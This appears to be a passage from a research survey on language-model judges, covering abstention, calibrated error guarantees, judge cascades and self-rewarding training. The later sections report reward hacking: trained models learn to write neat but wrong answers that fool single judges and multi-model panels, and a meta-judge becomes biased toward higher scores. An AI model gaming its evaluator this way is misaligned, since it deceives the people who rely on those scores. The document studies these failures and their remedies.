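High abstention rates can also mean refusing whole topics. Ye and Ng's model got its lowest scores from GPT-4 on coding, so a system that refused every coding question would raise the mean from 6.17 to at least 6.42, the average for everyday matters, without assessing a single response. Programmers would get no answers, even when the model had written good code. When Ren and colleagues withheld summaries, the system similarly discarded those of chat dialogues and Reddit stories first, and kept nearly all those of news articles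 until the abstention rate passed 30%.

The order was sensible in that case because the summaries discarded first were worse on average. But the overall curve doesn't show how the effects differ between topics. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps in accuracy between groups. Reporting coverage and quality separately for each topic would show whether some topics lose more responses than others and whether the gaps in quality widen.

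A threshold chosen on one kind of data may fail on another. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer factual questions and then estimate whether each answer was correct. They used 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA to convert these estimates into probabilities, and showed an answer only if its probability exceeded 0.65. This threshold should have kept the share of wrong answers among those shown to at most 35%. The share was 23.0% on new TriviaQA questions, but 63.2% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. These rates are somewhat too high because the grading required an exact match, and a reviewer found correct answers that it had marked wrong.

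Raising the threshold to 0.85 did not solve the problem. The system then showed answers to only two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and one of 500 NQ-Open questions, and the NQ-Open answer was wrong. Training a separate model to recognise correct answers helped more. At the 0.65 threshold, it cut the error rate to 16.2% on TriviaQA and 45.7% on NQ-Open, though the NQ-Open rate was still well above 35%.

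On new data, the scores may shift up or down but keep the right order, in which case a small labelled sample is enough to reset the threshold η. The order may also get worse, and then no threshold restores the old curve. There are signs of this in Terven and colleagues' results, where the chance that a correct answer outranked a wrong one fell from 78% on TriviaQA to 65% on NQ-Open.

Kamath and colleagues found the same problem with a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Half the questions in their test set came from other sources, and the model was overconfident on those. To be right on 80% of the questions it answered, it could answer only 48.2% of the test set, whereas ranking the same answers perfectly by correctness would have allowed 74.9%. They then trained a small classifier to predict the model's errors, using some unfamiliar questions from a source that was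 not in the test. This raised the share it could answer at the same accuracy to 56.1%. Training the classifier on Wikipedia questions alone gave 53.7%, so the unfamiliar questions helped even though they came from a different source than the test questions. Self-J's judges could probably benefit from more varied training instructions in the same way, but Ye and Ng drew their curves only for instructions from the collection they had trained on.

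## Letting the judge decline a verdict: error guarantees at a chosen coverage

Selective instruction following withholds responses that the judge scores low. A system can instead withhold the judge's low-confidence verdicts, whether favourable or not. This is useful when a judge compares models or labels data, because a person or a stronger model can decide those cases. With some labelled examples, a developer can also guarantee how often the remaining verdicts are right.

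### The guarantee in Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked with pairwise judges. Each verdict has a confidence c between 0 and 1. The verdict stands if c is at least λ, and otherwise the judge abstains. The user chooses a tolerated disagreement rate α and a failure probability δ. The method then looks for a λ that satisfies

P( judge agrees with the human majority | c ≥ λ ) ≥ 1 − α

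with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first probability is the agreement rate among kept verdicts, and the second allows for an unlucky choice of labelled examples. If α and δ are both 0.1 and many developers each set a threshold using their own sample of human preferences, at least 90% of them will get a threshold that gives 90% agreement or better. The others may get less without knowing it. The guarantee also doesn't apply to individual verdicts.

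### Confidence from simulated annotators

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the judge gives to its own verdict, but this is usually too high. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by 0.217 on average.

Jung and colleagues replace it with simulated annotators. They show the judge five choices made by one human annotator and ask it to predict that person's choice in a new case. They repeat this with examples from four other annotators and average the probabilities. If the five runs give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.7.

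This cut GPT-4-turbo's average gap to 0.095. The chance that a verdict people agreed with had higher confidence than one they disagreed with rose from 64% to 72%. For the much weaker Mistral-7B, it rose from 46%, worse than guessing, to 63%.

Jung and colleagues say the method needs no external supervision, but its prompts contain 25 human preferences, and it is unclear how much these matter. When they assigned the preferences at random, GPT-4-turbo's gap on AlpacaEval was still only 0.113 and the chance of a correct ordering was 70.5%, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt. Real preferences mattered more on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. There, the chance of a correct ordering was 73.1% with the simple measure, 73.4% with random preferences and 75.5% with real ones.

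### From 12 disagreements to an upper bound

To set λ, Jung and colleagues use a calibration set, usually 500 cases with known human preferences. The disagreement rate among the kept cases may be low by luck, so they compute an upper confidence bound. With m kept verdicts and w disagreements, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the rate R for which

P( Binomial(m, R) ≤ w ) = δ

In other words, if the true rate were any higher than R, so few disagreements would occur with a probability below δ.

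Suppose a judge keeps 200 verdicts, people disagree with 12 of them (6%), and the target is at most 10% disagreement with δ = 0.05. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of 12 or fewer disagreements would be only 3.2%. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is 9.5%, so the judge meets the target. It would fail with 13 disagreements, which raise the bound to 10.1%. It would also fail with 12 if the user required 99% confidence, because the bound would then be 11.1%. With 3 disagreements in 50 verdicts, the observed rate is still 6%, but the 95% bound is 14.8%.

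The bound applies to one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries hundreds of thresholds and picks the best is more likely to pick one that looks good only by chance. Jung and colleagues avoid this by starting from the highest threshold and lowering it until the bound first exceeds α, then using the last threshold that passed. This search can select a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α only if the first such threshold it reaches passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

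The search works best if higher confidence means more agreement. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this was not always true for GPT-4, even with simulated annotators. In principle, the fixed order of testing still protects the guarantee, but a cluster of confident mistakes can end the search early and reduce coverage. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to rank cases by how likely people are to agree with the judge. In their experiments, this ranking met the target agreement more often, but training the network requires human labels.

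### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A judge with low confidence in its verdict can pass the case to another judge instead of abstaining. In Jung and colleagues' cascade, Mistral-7B judges every case first. Cases where its confidence is below a threshold go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and those where GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence is also too low go to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is too low as well, the system abstains. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the cases that reach it. Each threshold is allotted a third of the failure probability δ, so the chance that any of the three fails to meet its error guarantee is at most δ.

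The table compares the cascade with GPT-4-turbo alone. The threshold for GPT-4-turbo alone is the lowest at which observed disagreement in the calibration set is below the target, without a confidence bound. "Success" is the share of 1,000 random data splits in which agreement on the test cases reached the target. With δ = 0.1, it should be at least 90%.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Cascade: coverage | Cascade: success | GPT-4 without the bound: coverage | GPT-4 without the bound: success |
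|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J test set | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

At about the same coverage, the cascade meets the target nine times in ten instead of about half the time. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of the kept verdicts.

The savings depend on how many annotators the judges simulate. With one prompt per judge and an 80% agreement target on Chatbot Arena, the cascade cost 21.5% as much as using GPT-4-turbo for every case. The cascade judged 77.6% of cases and agreed with people on 80.2% of those, while GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 77.8% of all cases. Replacing GPT-4-turbo in the cascade with the cheaper Mixtral lowered the cost to 12.6% and coverage to 68.3%.

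With five simulated annotators and a target of 85%, however, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo call per case. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much as that call and covered 60.9% of cases instead of 63.2%. The extra annotators more than quadrupled the cost for 2.3 percentage points of coverage, so one annotator per judge seems the better choice unless the cases left without a verdict are very expensive to resolve.

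### A guarantee that holds only on average

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) measure a pairwise judge's confidence with two calls, one for each order of the responses. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, the average is 0.55. Either call alone would make the judge look confident, but the average is near 0.5 because the judge mostly favors whichever response comes first.

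For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time with this measure, compared with 60% for simulated annotators. Part of the difference may be because Badshah and colleagues counted the votes of five simulated annotators instead of averaging probabilities, which leaves only three possible levels of confidence.

SCOPE also has a more permissive rule for the threshold. The calibration set must satisfy

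disagreements − α × kept verdicts ≤ −1

With 200 kept verdicts and α = 0.1, SCOPE allows 19 disagreements, while the Clopper–Pearson bound with δ = 0.05 allows 12. But SCOPE's guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate at a particular developer's threshold may well exceed the target. With a 10% error target on MT-Bench, coverage was 25% for a 7B judge, 50% for the 14B and 32B judges, and 54% for a 70B judge. SCOPE needs the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

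### Whether people also disagree about the abstained cases

A judge may be unsure because people disagree or because it lacks the knowledge to decide. To see which applied, Jung and colleagues had three to five new annotators compare the responses in each of 600 Chatbot Arena cases. Annotators disagreed more on the cases where the cascade abstained, with an average of 81.5% siding with the majority, compared with 90.2% when it gave a verdict. The two sets of cases did not differ significantly in simple features such as how much the two responses overlapped in wording.

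But people still agreed on many of the abstained cases. If every annotator had tossed a coin, the average majority would have been 69% to 75% for panels of this size, well below the observed 81.5%. Some of the abstentions must therefore come from the judge's limitations, and a stronger judge can reduce those.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately, so that experts can label the cases where the judge's ignorance is greatest. Lail tested this on sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. For the same number of new labels, choosing cases by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. Choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels did about as well as choosing by estimated ignorance.

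Asking the judge to rate its own confidence works badly. In another of Lail's experiments, a GPT-5.6 model predicted the rolls of loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when it contained a little, although its predictions were equally poor in both cases. When the description made the answer nearly certain, its predictions were almost perfect, but its confidence was only 15.

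Genuine disagreement among annotators also limits what the guarantee means. Jung and colleagues count a verdict as right if it matches the majority, even if two in five annotators preferred the other response. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied judges of code summaries and descriptions of code changes, found that where human raters disagree, comparing judges with a pooled human label often makes them look as good as people, or better.

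### Searching the web before abstaining

When a judge lacks knowledge, it can look for evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge decides without a reference answer whether an answer to a factual question is correct.

1. The judge answers true or false from memory. If its uncertainty, computed from the probabilities of the two words, is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
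2. Otherwise a program searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The judge answers again, and the new verdict stands if its uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still unsure, it abstains.

In one example, Qwen3-14B accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a SpongeBob character and called this "a well-documented fact". After the search, it correctly rejected the answer, because the actor was Johnny Depp.

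The table shows coverage at different error targets for answers written by Qwen3-8B. Each dataset has 2,000 questions, half of them for calibration. HotpotQA is harder because its questions require combining several facts.

| Judge | TriviaQA, 5% | TriviaQA, 10% | TriviaQA, 20% | HotpotQA, 10% | HotpotQA, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 39% | 91% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 63% | 100% | 4% | 74% |
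| Qwen3-14B | 21% | 78% | 100% | 26% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 61% | 100% | 30% | 85% |

Qwen3-8B with search results meets a 20% error target on TriviaQA without abstaining, because it is right 84% of the time. At a 5% target, even the largest judge abstains on about four in five questions. Larger Qwen judges generally cover more questions, but the smaller Llama-3.1-8B matches Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA.

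The second attempt raises coverage, but the search results account for only part of the gain. On HotpotQA at a 20% target, Qwen3-8B covered 5% of questions from memory and 74% with the search step. When Badshah and colleagues used the search prompt but left the results blank, the model still covered 57%. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from the different prompt, perhaps because it made the judge less likely to accept an answer it could not confirm. The search results added the remaining 17 points. They can also lower a judge's confidence, as they did on 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the dataset.

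The formal guarantee for these figures is incomplete because the program tries every pair of thresholds and picks the one with the highest coverage, and pairs have no single order from strict to lenient in which to test them. Badshah and colleagues tried correcting for the number of pairs. At a 20% error target, the correction cut Qwen3-8B's coverage from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open. It is much stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds keep almost the same cases. Average error stayed below the target without it. A developer who needs the full guarantee could choose the pair on one part of the labelled data and test only that pair on the rest.

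### The labels a guarantee requires

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases come from the same source as the cases the judge will assess. Small differences may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others, the cascade still met its 85% target in 91% of runs, with coverage of 55% instead of 63%. But a new subject, a new version of the judge or a new model writing the responses can change the error rate, and the developer then has to recalibrate.

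The number of labels needed depends on the target error rate. With δ = 0.05, even a judge that never disagrees with people needs at least 29 kept verdicts to certify an error rate of at most 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. These counts include only kept verdicts, so a judge with 25% coverage needs about four times as many labelled cases. More labels also raise coverage. On HotpotQA at a 20% target, Qwen3-8B covered 55% of questions after calibration on 200 cases, 74% after 1,000 and 77% after 1,500.

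A judge trained without human labels, such as Self-J or J1, therefore still needs some human labels before anyone can certify its agreement with people. A few hundred may be enough, far fewer than the 10,000 human annotations in HelpSteer2. Pointwise judges also need a definition of disagreement, because two scores rarely match exactly. A developer could count a score as wrong if it is more than one point from the human score, and use the probability that Self-J assigns to scores within that range as its confidence.

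A stronger model can label the calibration set instead, but the guarantee then covers agreement with that model. Suppose a judge agrees with GPT-4 on 90% of the pairs it doesn't decline, and GPT-4 agrees with people on 78% of those pairs. The judge's agreement with people could be anywhere from 68%, if it differs from GPT-4 only where GPT-4 agrees with people, to 88%, if it differs only where GPT-4 disagrees with them.

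The labels in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* also come from a model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares each answer with a stored reference answer, so the error guarantee applies to agreement with that comparison. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 15% error target on NQ-Open, coverage was 56% with these labels. It fell to zero when answers had to match the reference word for word, because many correct answers then counted as wrong.

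### Agreement among models as a signal without labels

Agreement among several models can indicate confidence without labels. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solve the same problems independently. The panel's answer is the most common one, and its confidence is the share of models that gave that answer. A judge could check a response by comparing the response's final answer with the panel's.

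| Benchmark | Accuracy on all questions | Share with a unanimous answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Agreement works because different models tend to make different mistakes. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model and 0.47 for models from different companies. It fails when every model makes the same mistake, since the panel is then unanimous and wrong. In Liu's simplest model of this, the share of such questions is

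shared errors = s^M × P(all M models are wrong)

where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on 20% of questions and s is 0.5, they will agree on the same wrong answer 1.25% of the time. If s is 0.9, they will do so 13% of the time, and adding a fifth model would lower this only slightly.

On GPQA, the panel was unanimous on 26 questions, but its answers to 6 of them didn't match the answer key. Liu examined all six and found that in two, the panel was right and the grading program had failed to recognise the format. The other four mismatches came from habits or assumptions that all the models shared. In one, they gave an energy per mole where the key gave the same quantity per gram. In another, they all set up a physics problem in the same wrong way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

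On MMLU-Pro, the panel agreed on a wrong answer to 14.3% of all questions. Most of these errors must have a common cause, because four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only about once in 700 attempts. Liu's explanation, that wrong answers are bound to coincide in a multiple-choice format, therefore can't account for most of them. Grading problems may be part of the cause, because the panel's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA is surprisingly low for such strong models.

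Open-ended responses are harder because they have no final answer to match, so the models can only compare verdicts. Shared errors may be common there too. In Han and Kim's test, the three inexpensive judges disagreed with the same user votes far more often than independent errors would explain.

Unanimity therefore cannot replace calibration, because without labels no one can tell whether unanimous verdicts are 99.5% accurate, as on one benchmark, or 70.2% accurate, as on another. Unanimity can still serve as the confidence measure in a calibrated system. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid whatever the source of the scores, and the better the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones, the more verdicts the judge can keep at the same error target.

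## Using the judge as a reward, and how models learn to exploit it

A judge can do more than assess finished responses. It can choose among several drafts, send weak ones back for rewriting, or supply the reward that trains the model that writes them. These uses put growing pressure on the judge's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

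score = true quality + bias + noise

where bias is a steady preference for something other than quality, such as length or a confident tone. If one draft has a quality of 7 and another has a quality of 6 and a bias of 2, the judge picks the worse one. Such drafts turn up more often as the system draws more of them, and training can make the model produce them on purpose. Reward hacking is the usual name for training that raises the score without raising the quality.

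### Choosing the best of 32 responses

Ye and Ng had WizardLM-13B write 32 responses to each AlpacaEval instruction and kept the one their judge scored highest. They used the judges trained on Vicuna's responses, which transferred best to other models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the chosen response to one from text-davinci-003 (AlpacaEval version 1) or GPT-4 Turbo (version 2).

| How the response was chosen | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
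|---|---|---|
| No selection | 89.17% | 12.03% |
| Judge trained on similarity to the reference | 90.87% | 14.47% |
| Self-J | 92.48% | 15.90% |
| Judge trained on self-ratings | 93.11% | 17.18% |

All three judges helped, and Self-J's 15.90% is about the same as GPT-4 0613's 15.76%. Selecting drafts with Self-J also improved each of the other four models, and selecting from more drafts gave better results.

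The judge trained on self-ratings did best here, although its scores agree less well with GPT-4's across instructions. As with the ranking of 95 systems, similarity to the reference helps little, because it mainly indicates which instructions get good answers, and all 32 drafts answer the same instruction. It may even lower the score of a good draft that differs from GPT-4's answer. However, the judge trained on self-ratings leads Self-J by only 1.3 points, about the standard error of a single win rate on 805 instructions.

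AlpacaEval can show only that GPT-4 prefers the selected responses. Programs allow a stricter test because they can be run. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them without seeing the tests. With one program per problem, the share the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge chose the best of 16, the difference grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the judge, the difference at 16 programs was 38 points.

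### Rewriting weak responses

Ye and Ng also used the judge's score to guide revision. The model is given the instruction, its response and the score, writes feedback on the response, and uses that feedback to rewrite the response. When WizardLM rewrote all its responses to the 850 test instructions, the average score GPT-4 gave them rose only from 6.69 to 6.85. For Ye and Ng's own tuned model, it rose from 6.17 to 6.24. Rewriting only the responses that scored below a threshold also raised the average.

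The gains are probably small because a score of 4 shows that something is wrong but not what, so the model has to find its own mistake. Ye and Ng did not test revision without the score, so the judge may have contributed even less than these figures suggest. Critiques from a judge such as IF-CRITIC, which explains each failed constraint, would give the model more information to use in its revision.

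### Turning verdicts into training

Most of the studies below train models by direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The judge picks a winning response w and a losing response l to the same instruction. If p is the probability that the model now gives a response and p₀ the probability it gave before training, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[p(w) / p₀(w)] − β log[p(l) / p₀(l)] )

This is the reward model's loss with β log(p / p₀) in place of the score r, so DPO needs no separate reward model. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.47 once the winner is 7.4 times as likely as before and the loser is one-twentieth as likely. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The only part of the judgment the loss uses is which response won, so a wrong verdict affects training as strongly as a right one.

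### Models that reward themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model, Llama 2 70B, as both writer and judge.

1. A separate model, Llama-2-Chat 70B, writes new instructions modelled on existing ones.
2. The model being trained writes four responses to each instruction.
3. The same model scores every response out of 5, three times, and a program averages the scores.
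4. The highest- and lowest-scored responses become a pair for DPO, unless they tie.
5. The trained model repeats the process.

Over two rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its judging also improved, although no new examples of judging were added to the training data. It put 81.7% of response pairs in the same order as human rankings, up from 78.7%.

But most of the model's skill as a judge came from human data. Before the first round, Yuan and colleagues had tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which they kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. Tuning on the answers alone gave 65.1% accuracy. The judging examples added 13.6 points, and self-training added 3.0. Yuan and colleagues consider the judging examples useful but not strictly necessary.

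The average response also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. GPT-4 tends to favour long responses, so length may account for some of the improvement on AlpacaEval. Members of the research team also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 instructions, but people may favour long responses too. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking had occurred.

Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to increase them by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

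### Judging the judgments

Self-rewarding trains the model to write better responses but doesn't directly train it to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, played by the same model. The model scores each response 11 times. For the response whose scores vary most, the meta-judge compares the written judgments in pairs, in both orders, and decides which judgment in each pair applies the scoring rules better. The best and worst judgments form a DPO pair that trains the judge.

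Wu and colleagues also limit response length by choosing the shortest of the responses that score close to the top as the winner and the longest of those close to the bottom as the loser. The AlpacaEval figures below are win rates corrected for length.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Tuned on judging examples from human rankings | 25.5% | 24.2% |
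| Four rounds of self-rewarding with length control | 35.5% | 27.3% |
| Four rounds of meta-rewarding | 39.4% | 29.1% |

Meta-rewarding gained 3.9 points over self-rewarding on AlpacaEval. The 1.8 points on Arena-Hard are within the margin of error.

The gain may not come from better judging. After four rounds, the meta-rewarded model's choices among its own responses matched GPT-4's 64.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the self-rewarded model. The meta-rewarded model did better on pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, 57.4% to 53.0%, but there were only 170 pairs.

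The meta-judge also developed a bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it at first chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time, and after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. Training on these choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Adding a meta-judge did not remove the problem of a biased judge, because the same model filled both roles.

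### Judging with references in view

Neither method gives the judge anything to check a response against. Shi and colleagues supplied reference answers from DeepSeek-V3. They tuned two models on those answers, then applied one round of DPO, comparing different ways of choosing the winning and losing responses. One way used ArmoRM, a reward model of about the same size as the two models, trained on outside preference data. Another used BERTScore, which measures how similar a response is to the reference.

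| How the pairs were chosen | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Self-judging without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Self-judging with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

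With references, self-judging matches ArmoRM on Llama and does slightly better on Qwen, so a developer with good reference answers may not need preference data. Self-judging without references already improves on the tuned model by 11.6 to 16.3 points, and references add another 2.3 to 5.6. Similarity alone does much worse on AlpacaEval than either form of self-judging, which is consistent with its weak results in best-of-32 sampling.

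References helped both models substantially on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they helped Llama considerably but Qwen less, perhaps because Qwen had less instruction-following training before the experiment.

These results are better evidence than Yuan and colleagues' win rates, because the AlpacaEval scores correct for length. But GPT-4 models still judged the responses on both benchmarks, so the scores might not reveal whether a trained model had learned to write plausible errors that language models fail to detect.

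### An audit with hidden answers

Zhou looked for such errors by applying self-rewarding to GSM8K, school math problems with known answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without a reference answer. DPO then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou kept the known answers out of the prompts and the training, so comparing the model's answers with them gave an independent measure of accuracy.

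On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The training was short, with 128 questions per round. In a longer version with five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly improve.

Both the judge and the answers had changed. Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess the wrong answers to a sample of 128 problems, and it accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty. When Zhou repeated the training with the known answers as the reward, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not outpace it, so DPO itself was not the cause.

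How large can the gap between acceptance and accuracy get? Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

acceptance rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f

gap = acceptance rate − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t)

The last term can only reduce the gap, and f is at most 1, so

gap ≤ 1 − a

Before training, 20.9% of the model's answers were correct. The judge accepted 96.4% of the correct answers and 65.1% of the incorrect ones, so it accepted 71.6% overall. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy was therefore 50.7 percentage points. Training increased the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepted, and the gap grew to 73.5 points. If accuracy stays the same, the gap can be at most 79.1 points, which would mean the judge accepted every answer.

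For a given accuracy, the bound follows arithmetically from the fact that no acceptance rate can exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The more useful finding is that training came close to the bound when accuracy was low.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
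| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The largest gaps appeared when Zhou turned off the models' reasoning and had them return only a final answer and a brief trace, which kept accuracy low on problems they could otherwise solve. With reasoning on, the gap was under 9 points, though this was measured in only one training run. It was small mainly because the models gave few wrong answers, and the judge still accepted 54% of those. A model working on problems at the edge of its ability would make many more errors, and people most want an automatic judge for such problems.

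Exploitation also does not occur in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A developer who ran the training only once could easily conclude that the method was safe.

### Why a panel of judges does not solve it

One defence is to require different judges to agree. Zhou gave the wrong answers to Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after. The average after training across the three runs was 65%.

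The judges' individual error rates explain much of this failure. After training, the three judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. Even if their mistakes were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer about 48% of the time (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges helped little.

Shared preferences account for the rest. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible and half look clumsy, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the clumsy ones, or 50% overall. Independent judges would all accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these three do so 36.5% of the time because they tend to fail on the same answers. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the figure rises to 73%. Majority votes and other rules that count acceptances have the same weakness, since a more plausible error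 is more likely to win each judge's vote.

Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. The model had learned to write errors that convince language models in general. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

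Zhou compared several procedures on the wrong answers that Qwen3-4B wrote after training, with Qwen3-4B as the judge. The remedy that worked had the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the one under review.

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Score the answer | 90.6% |
| Score it, with an instruction to solve the problem and reject if unsure | 71.9% |
| Write down an answer first, then accept only a match | 1.2% |
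| Solve the problem without seeing the answer, then accept only a match | 1.0% |

The two middle figures come from the sample of 128 problems, which contained about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is a single mistake. The last figure comes from the full test set. The judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers there, so its low error rate doesn't come from rejecting everything.

The method works because a judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Telling the judge to solve the problem doesn't guarantee that it will do so independently, because its output format puts the score before the explanation and the model may choose a score without doing the arithmetic.

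Zhou also trained with a reward from the version of the judge that solves the problem without seeing the model's answer. This prevented exploitation, as the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the model's accuracy in mathematics did not improve.

The experiment probably overstates how much answering first helps, because the judge was in effect a much stronger model than the writer. Qwen3-4B solved only about 20% of the test problems as a writer with its reasoning suppressed, but about 93% as a judge working out its own answer. A judge and writer of equal ability would share more mistakes. The coding test gives some idea of what happens then. Answering first reduced the gap at 16 programs from 38 to 23 points for the 8B judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7B judge, which could not solve most of the problems. Krumdick and colleagues similarly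 found that judges gain little from their own reference answers on questions they can't answer correctly.

### What carries over to open-ended instructions

Exact comparison doesn't work for a letter or a travel plan, because the judge's own version will almost never match the response. The judge can still use its version as a reference. Shi and colleagues tested a prompt of this kind on pairs of responses that people had compared. Writing an answer first raised the average accuracy of 11 open judges from 72.3% to 73.3%, and from 61.7% to 66.7% on the pairs designed to mislead. These gains are much smaller than the near-elimination of errors in mathematics, although none of these responses came from a model trained to fool the judge. Zhou suggests that judges could instead commit to a checklist or a set of tests before reading the response, but has not tried it.

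Reward hacking itself does carry over. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models trained against small judges built on Qwen3-1.7B eventually got very high scores from those judges, while their scores from the much larger gpt-oss-120b fell. When the training judges gave only a verdict, the gpt-oss-120b scores fell to a very low level. When the judges reasoned first, those scores reached a higher peak and then declined less. Stopping the training early would therefore have helped, but knowing when to stop would have required a better evaluator.

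Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ordering for short stories, but their final evaluator gave only verdicts, while gpt-oss-120b reasons before giving its verdict. In both studies, the judges that did better worked the same way as the final evaluator, so each result may partly reflect preferences that similar judges share.

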